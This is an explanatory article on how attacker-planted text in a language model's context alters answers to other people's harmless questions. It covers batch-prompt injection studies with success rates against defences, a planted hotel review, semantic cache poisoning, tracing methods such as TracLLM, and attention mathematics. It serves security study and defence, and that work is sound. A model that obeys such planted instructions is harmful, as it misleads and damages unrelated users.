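# Why attacker-controlled text in the context can change a language model's answer to a harmless question

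## What the model is given, and how to tell that nearby text changed the answer

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes a continuation of it. The text often comes from several people at once: the company that runs the service, the person asking a question, and whoever wrote the web pages or documents the software has fetched. All of them can affect the answer, including people the questioner has never heard of. When one of them writes text to take control of what the model does, security researchers call this prompt injection.

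In a simple case, a service receives one question from each of five strangers and packs them into a single prompt (the text that software sends to the model), numbered one to five. The model writes five numbered answers, and the service sends each to the person who asked. This practice, called batch prompting, saves money when every question needs the same long preamble, such as a document or a set of worked examples, because the model processes the preamble once instead of five times. Now suppose that the third person adds to an arithmetic problem a sentence about how the model must write every answer in the set. Yue and Yao (2025), in *Efficient but Vulnerable*, built 8,000 prompts of this kind. Some of the added sentences were instructions to add extra material to each answer, such as a link to a website. Others interfered with the model's working so that it got sums wrong. On average,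 the attack succeeded more often than it failed on each of the seven models in the study, even though the other four people had only asked a question.

Each of those four questions is a benign query, a harmless request from someone who did not write the attacker's text. The third person's extra sentence is planted text, meaning text in the model's input whose wording an attacker controls. Planted text can also reach the model through a document, a tool result or some other outside source. If it then makes the model do what the attacker wants, the attack is called an indirect prompt injection.

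### From separate messages to one sequence

A model reads and writes tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw known as sampling, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is, and at temperature zero the software always takes the likeliest token. If *x* is everything the model received, the probability of a whole answer is a product:

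p(answer) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Every factor depends on *x* and on the tokens already written. A small change in the probabilities for an early token can therefore change the rest of the answer.

The context is the whole sequence of tokens that the model reads before it produces its next token. In a product, the user may have written very little of it. A context might open with system text, in which the operator sets out the model's job, followed by descriptions of the tools the model can call, notes saved from earlier sessions (the product's "memory"), passages retrieved by a search step, the output of a tool and, finally, the user's question. These are separate objects in the programmer's code, but software joins them into one sequence of tokens before the model runs. The *Transformers documentation*, for Hugging Face's widely used software library, describes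 a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". The library converts the role and content of each message into tokens, often with special control tokens in between. OpenAI documents a similar step for its harmony format, in which a renderer turns system text, developer instructions and tool descriptions into tokens for the model.

A control token of this sort is a role tag, which marks whether text comes from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. Role tags help, but they are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label, and the model has to learn what they mean during training. They also label whole messages, and one message can contain text from different authors. All five strangers' questions can sit under a single user tag, and a retrieved web page can hold an honest article and a hostile comment under a single tool tag.

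*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) represents the model's input as *z* = concat(*I*, *O*), where *I* is the trusted instructions from the operator and the user, and *O* is untrusted material such as retrieved records and tool output. An application can describe in words which text is trusted, but the model computes its next token from all of *z*. Most current language models are transformers, which build their internal representation of each token partly from other tokens. This context mixing is how text in *O* can influence the answer.

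### What counts as a change

Let *q* be a benign query, *C* the rest of the context and *A* the planted text. Asking the model *q* many times in context *C* gives a probability distribution over answers, P(answer | q, C). Adding *A* gives a second distribution, P(answer | q, C + A). The effect of *A* is the difference between the two.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* that comparing one answer given with the planted text to one given without it proves little, because each answer is a single random draw and two answers can differ when nothing has changed. Comparing the full distributions is infeasible, since the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. Many differences in wording also make no difference in meaning. They instead draw a fixed number of answers from each version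 of the input and score pairs of answers for similarity of meaning. They then compare the scores within the original set with the scores across the two sets. To test whether chance could explain the gap, they shuffle the answers between the sets many times and count how often a gap at least as large appears. The procedure gives the size of the shift and a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the change to the input had no effect. A high p-value is weak reassurance, because it means only that this similarity measure detected no shift, and the distributions may still differ in ways it misses.

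Often an investigator cares about one outcome, for instance whether the answer contains the attacker's link. The effect is then a single number:

effect on outcome E = P(E | q, C + A) − P(E | q, C)

Most studies report an attack success rate, the percentage of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. This rate estimates only the first term.

For the five strangers, the ideal Yue and Yao state is that the answer to each question should depend on that question and on none of the others. In the notation above, P(answer | q, C + A) should equal P(answer | q, C) for every possible *A*. In computer security, this property is called noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). They modelled a computer as a machine that takes commands from many users and shows each user some output. One group of users does not interfere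 with a second group if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Formally, deleting all of the first group's commands from any sequence of commands must leave the output unchanged for every member of the second group. The ideal for the five strangers is the same condition with planted text in place of the commands and a distribution of answers in place of the output, since their machine was deterministic and a language model that samples is not.

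Goguen and Meseguer also defined a group of users as isolated if no information flows into or out of it. Similarly, isolation for a language model means arranging the system so that planted text is never in the context that produces a given answer. A service that sends the five questions in five separate calls keeps the third person's sentence out of the other four contexts, but loses the saving from batching.

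Many useful products cannot meet the strict ideal. For example, a person who asks for a summary of a web page wants the answer to depend on the page, whoever wrote it. Alpay and Alpay therefore apply the comparison only to forbidden outcomes. Swapping a harmless document for a hostile one with the same permitted content must not change the probability of a violation by more than a small amount, ε. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, deals with leaks of private data and compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys untrusted content. Suppose an assistant's job is to tell anyone who requests a meeting when its owner is free. It violates noninterference because outsiders receive messages that depend on private data, but it passes Dongol's test as long as an attacker learns only what an ordinary meeting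 request would have revealed. It fails if an email can also get it to send out a password-reset code, since the reference agent would never do so.

### A test with three arms

Planted text makes the context longer and pushes other text further from the question, so comparing answers with and without it can't show that its content caused the difference. A careful test samples many answers from each of three contexts: the clean context, the same context with the planted text, and the same context with neutral filler of the same length in the same place.

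Studies disagree about whether length alone matters, so it is worth measuring each time. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that accuracy drops as the context grows, even when the added tokens contain little or nothing distracting. But in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) had five small open models look up a code number in a long text, and four of them kept an accuracy of 0.97 or higher when the filler was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence. On one of them, at lengths of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21 when the filler was instead statements that resembled the right one, some of which gave a rival number.

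Ordinary visible text on an unrelated subject is a safer filler than blank space or hidden text, both of which lowered accuracy in Liu's experiments. On a general-knowledge exam, about 4,000 tokens of blank space cut one model's score from 59.1 to 36.0 percent, while the same amount of neutral text cut it only to 57.5. In the look-up task at 32,000 tokens, visible filler did not reduce accuracy, but hiding the same filler from the model and keeping the gap it left reduced accuracy by 46 points.

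The right clean arm for the five strangers is their five questions in one prompt, without the planted sentence. According to *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), models do worse when they handle many items in one prompt, even with no attacker involved, and added length is unlikely to fully explain the loss. Using one question asked alone as the baseline would therefore mix the effect of batching with the effect of the attack.

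In an invented example, a traveller asks a booking assistant which of four hotels near a station to choose, and the assistant's software adds guest reviews to the context. The owner of Hotel D has planted a paragraph in one review to make the assistant recommend Hotel D. A tester draws 100 answers in each arm.

| Arm (invented figures) | Answers recommending Hotel D, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Clean context | 20 |
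| Neutral filler, same length and place | 24 |
| Planted text | 81 |

The gap between filler and clean, 4 points, estimates the effect of extra length alone. With 100 samples per arm, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the tester cannot tell this gap from zero. The gap between planted text and filler, 57 points, estimates the effect of the planted text's content and is far too large to be chance. The attack success rate would be 81 percent, but that figure includes recommendations Hotel D would have gotten anyway. Alpay and Alpay correct for this by subtracting the rate at which the outcome appears in a matched harmless control. The correction should usually be small in their experiments, where the outcome is an exact marker string that a model would hardly ever write by accident, but it is substantial for a choice among four hotels.

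The same figures show why comparing single answers is unreliable. If we compare one answer from the clean arm with one from the filler arm, about a third of the time only one will recommend Hotel D, even though the filler had almost no effect. If we compare one from the clean arm with one from the planted arm, they will agree about Hotel D roughly three times in ten, making a strong attack look like no attack. The three arms also don't show how the planted paragraph changed the answers. It might have worked by giving an order or just by praising the hotel, as a sincere rave review could. Testing this requires a fourth arm, with text that favours Hotel D but gives no orders.

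Some studies test many different prompts instead of sampling the same prompt repeatedly. Yue and Yao set the temperature to zero, where asking again should produce the same answer, and tested 80 batches of questions with 100 planted instructions per batch. This gives a good average over situations, but it can miss planted text that makes a bad answer more likely without making it the most likely answer.

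### Tracing one answer back to a passage

The three-arm test needs a suspect. After an incident there may be only a bad answer and a context of many thousand words. The natural approach is to delete passages one at a time and see which deletion matters. This is leave-one-out tracing, and it gives passage *i* the score

score of passage i = p(O | all passages) − p(O | all passages except i)

where *O* is the answer under investigation. It is Goguen and Meseguer's deletion test applied to one passage and one answer, and like any two-arm comparison it has no filler control.

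Leave-one-out also fails when two passages are each enough to produce the answer. Removing either one changes little because the other remains, so both get a low score. An attacker can cause this by repeating the planted text. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) inserted a malicious instruction five times into documents that averaged more than 10,000 words, cut the documents into 100-word passages and used each tracing method to select five likely sources of the answer. Only 17 to 21 percent of the passages selected by leave-one-out contained planted text. The reverse approach, which tries each passage alone, did very well in this test, but it found only 14 percent of the planted passages when two of them worked only in combination.

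TracLLM, the method Wang and colleagues propose, divides the passages into a handful of groups, scores each group, discards the low scorers, splits the rest in half and repeats until single passages remain. Part of the score is a Shapley value, a game-theory measure of how much a group adds on average when it joins different combinations of the others. Because many of those combinations are uninformative, TracLLM averages only the highest fifth of the contributions. It also runs leave-one-out and the one-passage-alone method, and keeps the highest score. With five copies of the instruction, 94 to 98 percent of the passages it identified contained planted text. For the pairs that worked only together, it found 95 percent.

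Naming a passage doesn't prove that it changed the answer, so Wang and colleagues removed the five passages that TracLLM named and measured the attacks' success again. With three copies of the instruction in each document, success rates on three sets of documents fell from 77, 96 and 88 percent to 3, 2 and 0 percent. The method also worked on an agent's memory, where the context was 50 stored experiences, three of them malicious. It takes six to eleven minutes per answer on long documents, so it suits investigations better than live monitoring. A trace can also find text that nobody planted as an attack. Google's AI search summaries once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because the context included a joke from the discussion site Reddit.

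### Changes that need no shared context

Two other things can make a model's answer vary with what strangers are doing, even though no stranger's text is in the context.

One is rounding. Servers process many people's requests together to use their chips fully. This is also called batching, but unlike in batch prompting, each request keeps its own context. At temperature zero the same context should always give the same answer, but often it does not. Horace He and others explained why in a September 2025 post for *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI lab Thinking Machines. According to the passage Willison (2025) quotes, the main cause is that the number of requests in a batch varies with the load on the server. Batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and that order affects how the results are rounded. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary of the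 post on OpenAI's community forum, gives an extreme example: adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ yields 0, while doing the subtraction first yields 0.1. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can determine which one is chosen, and the answers diverge from there. In the lab's test, 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different completions. With routines whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 were identical. Other people's requests can thus change the answer, but the meaning of those requests plays no part. A tester can alternate between the three arms so that all of them meet the same server conditions and the noise does not favour one.

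The other is a poisoned cache, which does involve a real attacker. Some services store past questions with their answers. When a numerical comparison of meaning rates a new question as similar enough to a stored one, the service returns the stored answer without calling the model. *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, NDSS security symposium, February 2026) describes an attack on such caches. The attacker sends a question that the service will treat as similar to a popular one but that draws a false or harmful answer, and the service stores the pair. Later users who ask the popular question get that answer. The attack succeeded 88 percent of the time on GPTCache, an open-source cache, and 82 to 89 percent of the time on the caching services of Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba.

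The attacker's text was only ever in the context of the attacker's own request, and no model read the victim's question, but to the victim this looks just like the effect of planted text. Giving each user a separate context would not help, because a stored answer passes from one user to another after the model has finished. Anyone running the three-arm test has to turn such caches off anyway, because with one on, a hundred samples may all be copies of the same stored answer.

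## How a transformer mixes text from different sources

Planted text can affect an answer only if information from its tokens reaches the position where the model computes the next token. In a transformer, this happens through attention, the only step that combines information from different positions.

### Inside one layer

A transformer first looks up a vector (a list of numbers, often thousands of them) for each token in the context. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, usually dozens of them. Each layer computes an update for every token and adds it to that token's vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because layers add to the total instead of replacing it, information from an early layer can remain through the last one. At the end, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token.

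Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, which consists of many attention heads that run in parallel and copy information between positions. The second is a feed-forward network, also called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately.

A head multiplies every token's vector by three matrices learned in training, to get a query, a key and a value. (A query in this sense is a vector that every token has. It has nothing to do with a user's question.) To update position *i*, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each position *j*, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Dividing by the square root of *d*, the length of the key, gives a score:

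s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

A function called softmax turns the scores into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

w_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_r exp(s_ir)

The weights are all positive and add up to 1. The head's output at position *i* is the average of the values under these weights:

o_i = Σ_j w_ij v_j

A token's key affects how much weight it gets, and its value determines what it contributes. If the text so far is "The letters from my aunt", an attention head at "aunt" may give most of its weight to "letters", whose value carries the information that the subject is plural. The model then gives "are" a higher probability than "is".

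These formulas have no term for who wrote a token. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, describe a transformer as having no separation between the system prompt, the user's input and the model's own response. Role tags can still affect the output, but only through queries, keys and values, as any other token does.

### Adding planted text to one head

Take one head at one position, and let *B* be the original tokens that it can see. Let Z_B be the sum of their exponentiated scores and *o* the head's output. Now add planted tokens *A*. Let Z_A be the sum of their exponentiated scores, and o_A the output the head would give if it saw only them. By the definition of a weighted average, the exponentiated scores times the values add up to Z_B·o for the original tokens and Z_A·o_A for the planted ones. With both in the context, the head adds the two totals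 and divides by the combined sum:

o′ = (Z_B·o + Z_A·o_A) / (Z_B + Z_A)

Writing a = Z_A / (Z_A + Z_B), this becomes

o′ = (1 − a)·o + a·o_A

He, Zhou and colleagues derived this identity in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) to explain prefix-tuning, which adapts a model by training extra vectors placed in front of the input at every layer while leaving the model's own weights unchanged. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) writes the same output as a single fraction, with one sum for the prefix and one for the input in both the numerator and the denominator. The quantity *a* is the planted text's attention share, the fraction of one head's attention weight at one position that falls on that text.

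The identity is exact for one head as long as the original tokens keep the queries, keys and values they had before. In later layers they do not, for reasons that come up below. Subtracting *o* from both sides gives the size of the change:

o′ − o = a·(o_A − o)

Planted tokens that receive only a small share of an attention head's attention can still matter if their values are very different from what the head was already producing. If their values average out to that same output, even a large share has no effect.

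Suppose the head sees four original tokens, each with a score of 2. Since e² is about 7.39, Z_B is 29.6.

| Planted tokens | Z_A | Attention share *a* |
|---|---|---|
| One, at score 4 | 54.6 | 65% |
| One, at score 0 | 1 | 3% |
| A hundred, at score 0 | 100 | 77% |

An attacker can therefore gain attention by planting tokens whose keys match the query well, or by planting many tokens. A better match takes less text, because the score is exponentiated. Raising one token's score by 4.6 has the same effect on Z_A as planting a hundred copies of it.

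An attacker's text also gets a smaller share of attention when the rest of the context is long. The same score-4 token's share drops from 65 percent to about 0.2 percent when it is among 4,000 original tokens at score 2. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves more generally that if scores stay within fixed bounds, each item's weight must shrink in proportion to 1/*n* as the number of items *n* grows. A single planted sentence in a long document therefore needs scores well above those of the surrounding text to keep a large share.

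Its share never reaches zero, though, because the exponential of any finite number is positive. A model can learn to give some kinds of text very low scores, but softmax always leaves every visible token some weight. (On real hardware, an extremely small weight may round to zero.)

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, tested how the amount of inserted text affects whole models. They used 21,919 prompts that ask for a fact, such as where the Eiffel Tower is, each paired with the true answer and a false one. Before each prompt they put up to five copies of a sentence telling the model not to think of the false answer. One copy substantially raised the share of prompts on which the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, and further copies raised it more. They saw a similar pattern with true sentences stating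 that the false answer was wrong. The models (GPT-2, Gemma and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2) are old and small by current standards. Repetition also changes scores in later layers, so the whole effect cannot be attributed to a larger Z_A.

To explain the result, Jiang and colleagues constructed a one-layer transformer that recalls a token from related tokens in its context. Its query and key matrices are zero, so every score is the same and every token gets equal weight, regardless of relevance. Attention averages the context, and the value matrix converts the average into an answer. If enough of the context consists of tokens associated with a wrong answer, the model will probably produce that answer. Real attention heads do use relevance, but the construction shows that a transformer can do useful recall by only counting associations, and that true statements can easily cause such a transformer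 to answer wrongly.

### Text before the question and text after it

In almost all chat models, each position can draw information only from itself and earlier positions. A causal mask enforces this by setting the attention scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero.

Heads at the question's tokens give some weight to planted text that comes before the question, so that text can change the vectors that represent the question. Planted text that comes after the question cannot change those vectors, but the model generates its answer at positions that follow both, where heads can draw on both.

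With the five strangers, the third person's sentence can alter how the model represents the fourth and fifth questions but not the first and second. It can still affect all five answers, because the model has processed the whole prompt before it writes any of them. (When Yue and Yao looked inside a model during such an attack, they identified particular attention heads as responsible.)

In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) measured how much the order of a prompt matters in harmless reading tests, where a model answers a multiple-choice question about a passage. They ran 21 open models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on four such tests. Average accuracy was 69.3 percent when the passage came first and 54.5 percent when it came after the question and options.

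Ok and Lee checked two other explanations for the gap. Models might find the second order unfamiliar, but showing them up to five worked examples in that order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. Models might also forget the options by the end of the passage, but when asked to repeat them, they did so at least as accurately as in the better order. The causal mask fits the evidence better. Encoder-only models such as BERT have no such mask, so every token can attend to every other, and their average gap was 0.02 points.

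Ok and Lee also intervened inside the models. In the better order, they blocked the option tokens from attending to the passage and left all other attention alone, and accuracy fell from 69.3 to 42.5 percent. In the worse order, they used activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with one from another run to see whether the output changes. Copying in the option vectors from the better order raised accuracy from 54.5 to 60.5 percent. Repeating the options after the passage instead raised it to 62.8 percent.

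They conclude that models effectively could not use a passage that came last, since removing it barely changed accuracy. That is probably too strong, because the late passage still had about a third of the total influence on a gradient-based measure, which estimates how sensitive the prediction is to each token. The passage had four-fifths when it came first. The models also had to choose an option immediately after reading. When they could write out reasoning first, the gap between the two orders halved to 7.5 points, and in a larger model, Gemini, reasoning cut it by 83 percent. The reasoning tokens come after everything else, so they can combine the options with the passage.

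These passages were not hostile, so the accuracy figures cannot be read as attack success rates. The figures do show that text placed after a question cannot affect the answer by changing how the model represents the question. It can still affect the answer through the tokens the model generates, and a longer answer has more of those tokens.

### Through later layers and into the answer

After the first layer, every token after the planted text has given it some weight and carries a little of its information in its own vector. The second layer computes its queries, keys and values from these altered vectors, so the original tokens' scores and values differ from what they would have been without the planted text. The identity therefore no longer describes the full effect of the planted text.

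Petrov and colleagues work through a simplified case with one planted token at the start and two attention layers with nothing between them. Let μ be the planted token's value and α_i its attention share at position *i*. The identity gives the vector that enters the second layer at position *i*:

t_i′ = α_i μ + (1 − α_i) t_i

If *H* is the product of the second layer's query and key matrices, then the score between positions *i* and *j* in that layer is proportional to

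α_i α_j (μ·Hμ) + (1 − α_i) α_j (t_i·Hμ) + α_i (1 − α_j) (μ·Ht_j) + (1 − α_i)(1 − α_j) (t_i·Ht_j)

Only the last term contains the score the two tokens would have had without the planted token. The term with μ·Ht_j depends on how well the planted token's value matches each original token *j*, so it can raise the scores of some original tokens relative to others. Planted text can therefore change which parts of a legitimate document the model relies on, as well as add material of its own.

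Planted text can also influence the answer indirectly, through intermediate tokens. Suppose the position that generates the answer attends strongly to the question but barely to the planted text. If the planted text changed the question's vectors in an earlier layer, that change can still reach the answer position through the question.

Generation adds another route, because each token the model writes becomes part of the context. In the hotel example, a planted review might make the assistant begin its reply with "Hotel D". The rest of the reply will then probably explain why Hotel D is a good choice, even if no head gives the review further weight. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces such effects by building a graph that runs from the prompt through every generated token to the final output, and combining the influence along its paths.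 A method that looks only at direct links between the review and the last sentence of the reply would miss most of the review's effect.

### Position encodings and cached keys

Apart from the causal mask, attention does not take token order into account, because the score between two tokens depends only on their vectors. Designers therefore add position encodings. In some models, these are numbers added to each token's initial vector. Many current models instead rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that scores vary with the distance between tokens. Both methods encode where a token is, but not who wrote it.

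Inserting a passage also puts more distance between the tokens before it and the tokens after it, which can change the attention scores between them whatever the passage is about. This is one reason a fair test needs to compare the passage with filler of the same length, and it may help explain why hidden filler lowered accuracy in Liu's experiments.

Because the causal mask prevents later tokens from changing the vectors of earlier ones, the software computes each token's keys and values once per layer, stores them, and reuses them for every new token. This key-value cache does not change the mathematics of attention. It holds vectors and belongs to one context, unlike the caches of finished answers that an attacker can poison.

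Caching keys and values makes planted text harder to remove. Suppose an application discovers a hostile passage halfway through a conversation and deletes its entries from the cache. Attention heads can no longer give the passage any weight, but the model computed the cached keys and values for all later tokens while the passage was visible, so part of its influence remains. To remove all of it, the application has to discard any replies the model wrote after the passage and recompute the cache entries for the rest of the later text.

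### Measuring how much mixing takes place

Attention weights are easy to record but can be a misleading measure of influence, even within one layer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a token can receive a lot of attention and still have little influence if the model processes what it contributes through a path with weights near zero. Across layers, the vector at each position also accumulates information from other positions, so a head in the twentieth layer that gives 40 percent of its weight to the position of "letters" is not necessarily drawing on the word "letters".

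Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, found that attention weights beyond the first layer can be a poor guide to which words affect a model's answer. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural. To measure each word's importance, they replaced it with a placeholder and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They then compared this ranking of words with the ranking by attention weight, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, but between −0.11 and 0.29 in the other five.

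Their remedy, attention rollout, traces information back through the layers. To represent the residual stream, it averages each layer's table of attention weights with a table in which every token gives all its weight to itself. It then multiplies the averaged tables together. A second method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could flow from each input token to the output. In the last layer, the correlations rose to 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow.

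A small invented example shows what rollout can pick up. A context has three tokens, planted text P, a question Q and an answer position R, and the model has two layers. In the first layer, Q gives 40 percent of its weight to P. In both layers, R gives 2 percent to P, 90 percent to Q and 8 percent to itself. Anyone who looked only at R's attention would put the influence of P at 2 percent. After averaging, R's links are 0.01 to P, 0.45 to Q and 0.54 to itself, and Q's link to P is 0.20. Adding up the three routes from R back to P gives

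0.01 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.20 + 0.54 × 0.01 ≈ 0.105

or about 10 percent, most of it by way of the question.

Rollout's equal split between attention and the residual stream is only an assumption. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) found that other tokens contributed considerably less than half of a vector in the models they measured. On a ready-made model for classifying reviews as positive or negative, neither rollout nor flow did much better than raw attention, and none of the three had a correlation above 0.14 with a gradient-based measure of importance.

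Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* that Kobayashi and colleagues underestimate context mixing, because the vector that the residual stream carries forward already contains information that earlier layers mixed in.

The Value Zeroing method sets one token's value vector to zero in a given layer, leaves all queries and keys unchanged, and measures how far the other tokens' output vectors move. This removes only what the token contributes, whereas deleting the token from the input would also change the attention weights. The measurement covers the whole layer, including the feed-forward network, which attention weights do not reflect.

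One test of Value Zeroing used sentences in which a single word determines the right answer, such as a plural noun that requires "do" instead of "does". The model, BERT, was right 96 percent of the time, so it must have been using that word. Value Zeroing identified the word better than every other method tested across the layers, while raw attention weights did worse than random numbers. Combined over all layers, Value Zeroing's scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the effect of blanking out each word, or 0.31 after further training on the task. These correlations were modest, but they were the highest of any method in the comparison. The figures for raw attention were −0.10 and −0.07.

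Both studies used encoders without a causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in a model with one, their methods would overstate the importance of the earliest tokens unless researchers corrected for it, because more positions can attend to those tokens. *AttnTrace* (2025) provides some direct evidence from text-generating models. It presents a method for tracing an output back to the planted text that caused it. The simplest baseline, which averages the attention weights between each passage and the output, performed worse than the full method. A change in attention can still be a useful warning of an attack, but it does not measure how much the attack changed the answer.

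Researchers still usually check any such score by deletion, as they did for TracLLM. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes the standard test, in which researchers remove the top-ranked passages and measure how far the log-probability of the original response falls.

### Limits on what a prefix can do

The identity also implies a limit on planted text. Planted text multiplies every original token's attention weight by the same factor, 1 − a, so the ratios between those weights stay the same. In the worked example, each of the four original tokens has 25 percent of the attention before the score-4 token is added and about 9 percent after. Petrov and colleagues prove that a prefix can never change the relative attention among the tokens after it within the same layer. It can only shift the layer's output. A one-token prefix always shifts the output toward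 the same fixed vector, whatever the rest of the text contains, and a longer prefix can shift it in at most as many independent directions as the prefix has tokens.

Experiments on very small transformers showed the practical consequences. One model had learned to sort digits in ascending order, using an attention head that attended to the smallest digits first. Retraining all its weights to sort in descending order gave 85 percent accuracy. Training only a prefix gave 0 percent, because the head still attended to the smallest digits first. Another model had learned four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two), but its input didn't indicate which one to do. Adding a prefix selected the intended task at least 90 percent of the time. In a larger model, a prefix could even combine two known skills, sorting digits and then adding one to each, with 93 percent accuracy. But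 on a counting task that needed a new skill, accuracy with a prefix was 1 percent.

Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a similar conclusion with a different approach. They treat a trained model as a Bayesian predictor, which starts with expectations formed in training and updates them based on the context. A prompt can then shift the model among the possibilities it learned to expect, but some target tasks fall outside those possibilities and require changing the weights.

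The result about relative attention holds only within one layer and with the original tokens' vectors held fixed, which for ordinary text means the first layer. It also covers only text that comes before the content. The limit may not apply to ordinary text placed afterwards, because that text's vectors in deeper layers depend on what it follows. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly studied toy problems. They later showed that some transformers could compute practically any function given the right prefix, although such a model needs specially chosen weights.

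In any case, the limit offers little protection against planted text. A language model can already add a link to an answer, recommend a particular hotel or get a sum wrong. An attacker only needs to trigger one of these behaviors at the wrong moment, and a prefix is most effective at selecting among behaviors the model already has.

### Context as a temporary change to the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, found a way to express the effect of context as a change to the model itself. Consider one token in one layer. Let *h* be the output of attention at that token without the planted text, and h′ the output with it. The MLP begins by multiplying this vector by a weight matrix *W*. Dherin and colleagues looked for a change to *W* that would give the same result with the planted text absent, so that (W + ΔW)h = Wh′. The smallest such change, in terms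 of the sum of its squared entries, is

ΔW = W(h′ − h)hᵀ / ‖h‖²

Multiplying this matrix by *h* gives W(h′ − h), which is exactly the missing part. The matrix has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single vector.

For example, let *W* be the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged, and let h = (2, 0) and h′ = (2, 1). Then ΔW has one nonzero entry, which adds half of the first coordinate to the second and so turns *h* into h′. A vector at right angles to *h*, such as (0, 3), does not change.

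The theorem requires only that *h* is not zero. In a real transformer, the residual stream also carries the attention output around the MLP, so each layer needs an added term, equal to h′ − h, as well as the change to *W*. Dherin and colleagues tested the full version on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, which means fitting a straight-line rule to examples. The original model with the context and the altered model without it agreed to within about a millionth.

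The equivalence is exact because a rank-one change to a matrix can always make it produce a desired output from a given nonzero vector. The theorem therefore holds for any text and any weights, including those of an untrained model. The stored weights don't change, so nothing carries over to another person's context. ΔW also depends on *h*, so each token in each layer needs a different change. Dherin and colleagues could replace these changes with a single one for all tokens only approximately, and they tested that approximation on a one-layer model.

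The result connects planted text with model editing, in which researchers have altered facts stored in language models by making rank-one changes to MLP weights. Planted text can have an effect of the same mathematical form for the length of one context. However, an attacker cannot choose ΔW freely, because it depends on what attention extracts from the planted text using weights fixed in training. The result is therefore compatible with the limits that Petrov and colleagues found. When they directly trained a rank-one change to the MLPs of a four-layer model, the model reached 92 percent accuracy on the counting task, while a prefix with the same number of adjustable parameters scored 0.

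### Possible influence and harmful influence

The same mathematics applies to honest text. Attention brings an article into a summary the same way it brings in a hostile comment posted below the article, and neither *a* nor ΔW indicates which of the two the reader would want in the summary.

Planted text may also influence the model's internal vectors without any visible effect. If it lowers the probability of an answer from 99 percent to 97, hardly any users will get a different reply. When the temperature is zero, the same two-point shift can reverse a choice between two hotels at 51 and 49 percent. Which case applies depends on the scores and values the model computes for that text, and those come from its training.

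## Demonstrations: one party's text changes another party's answers

Experiments can measure how often one person's text changes another person's answer. The easiest case to measure is the five strangers in one prompt. They have no earlier conversation with the model, and it stores nothing about them, so any influence has to pass through the context they share.

### Five strangers in one prompt

Yue and Yao built their 8,000 prompts from 200 mathematics problems and 200 reading questions, taken from two public test sets and grouped into batches of five. They had GPT-4o write candidate attack instructions and kept 150 of them. Fifty were content attacks, which add material to every answer. The other 100 were reasoning attacks, which change the answers themselves, for example by having the model square every result. Half of the reasoning attacks were for mathematics and half for reading. They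 tested each batch with 50 content attacks and 50 reasoning attacks, one at a time, attaching each attack to a randomly chosen question.

GPT-4o also judged the results by comparing the answers with and without the planted instruction and counting how many of the five had changed as the attacker wanted. Its verdicts matched the human ones in 98.5 percent of a hand-checked sample.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | With a defensive instruction | With text written to counter the defence | Mathematics accuracy: clean, then under reasoning attacks |
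|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 46.2% | 80.9% | 92.0%, 24.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.8% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 96.2%, 38.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.0% | 49.1% | 58.0% | 78.4%, 20.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (100 prompts only) | 96.8% | 85.7% | 91.5% | 96.0%, 15.5% |

The success rates slightly overstate the harm to other people, because the judge counted all five answers, including the attacker's own. If the attacker's answer always complied, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall rate of 69.8 percent would correspond to about 62 percent for the other four answers.

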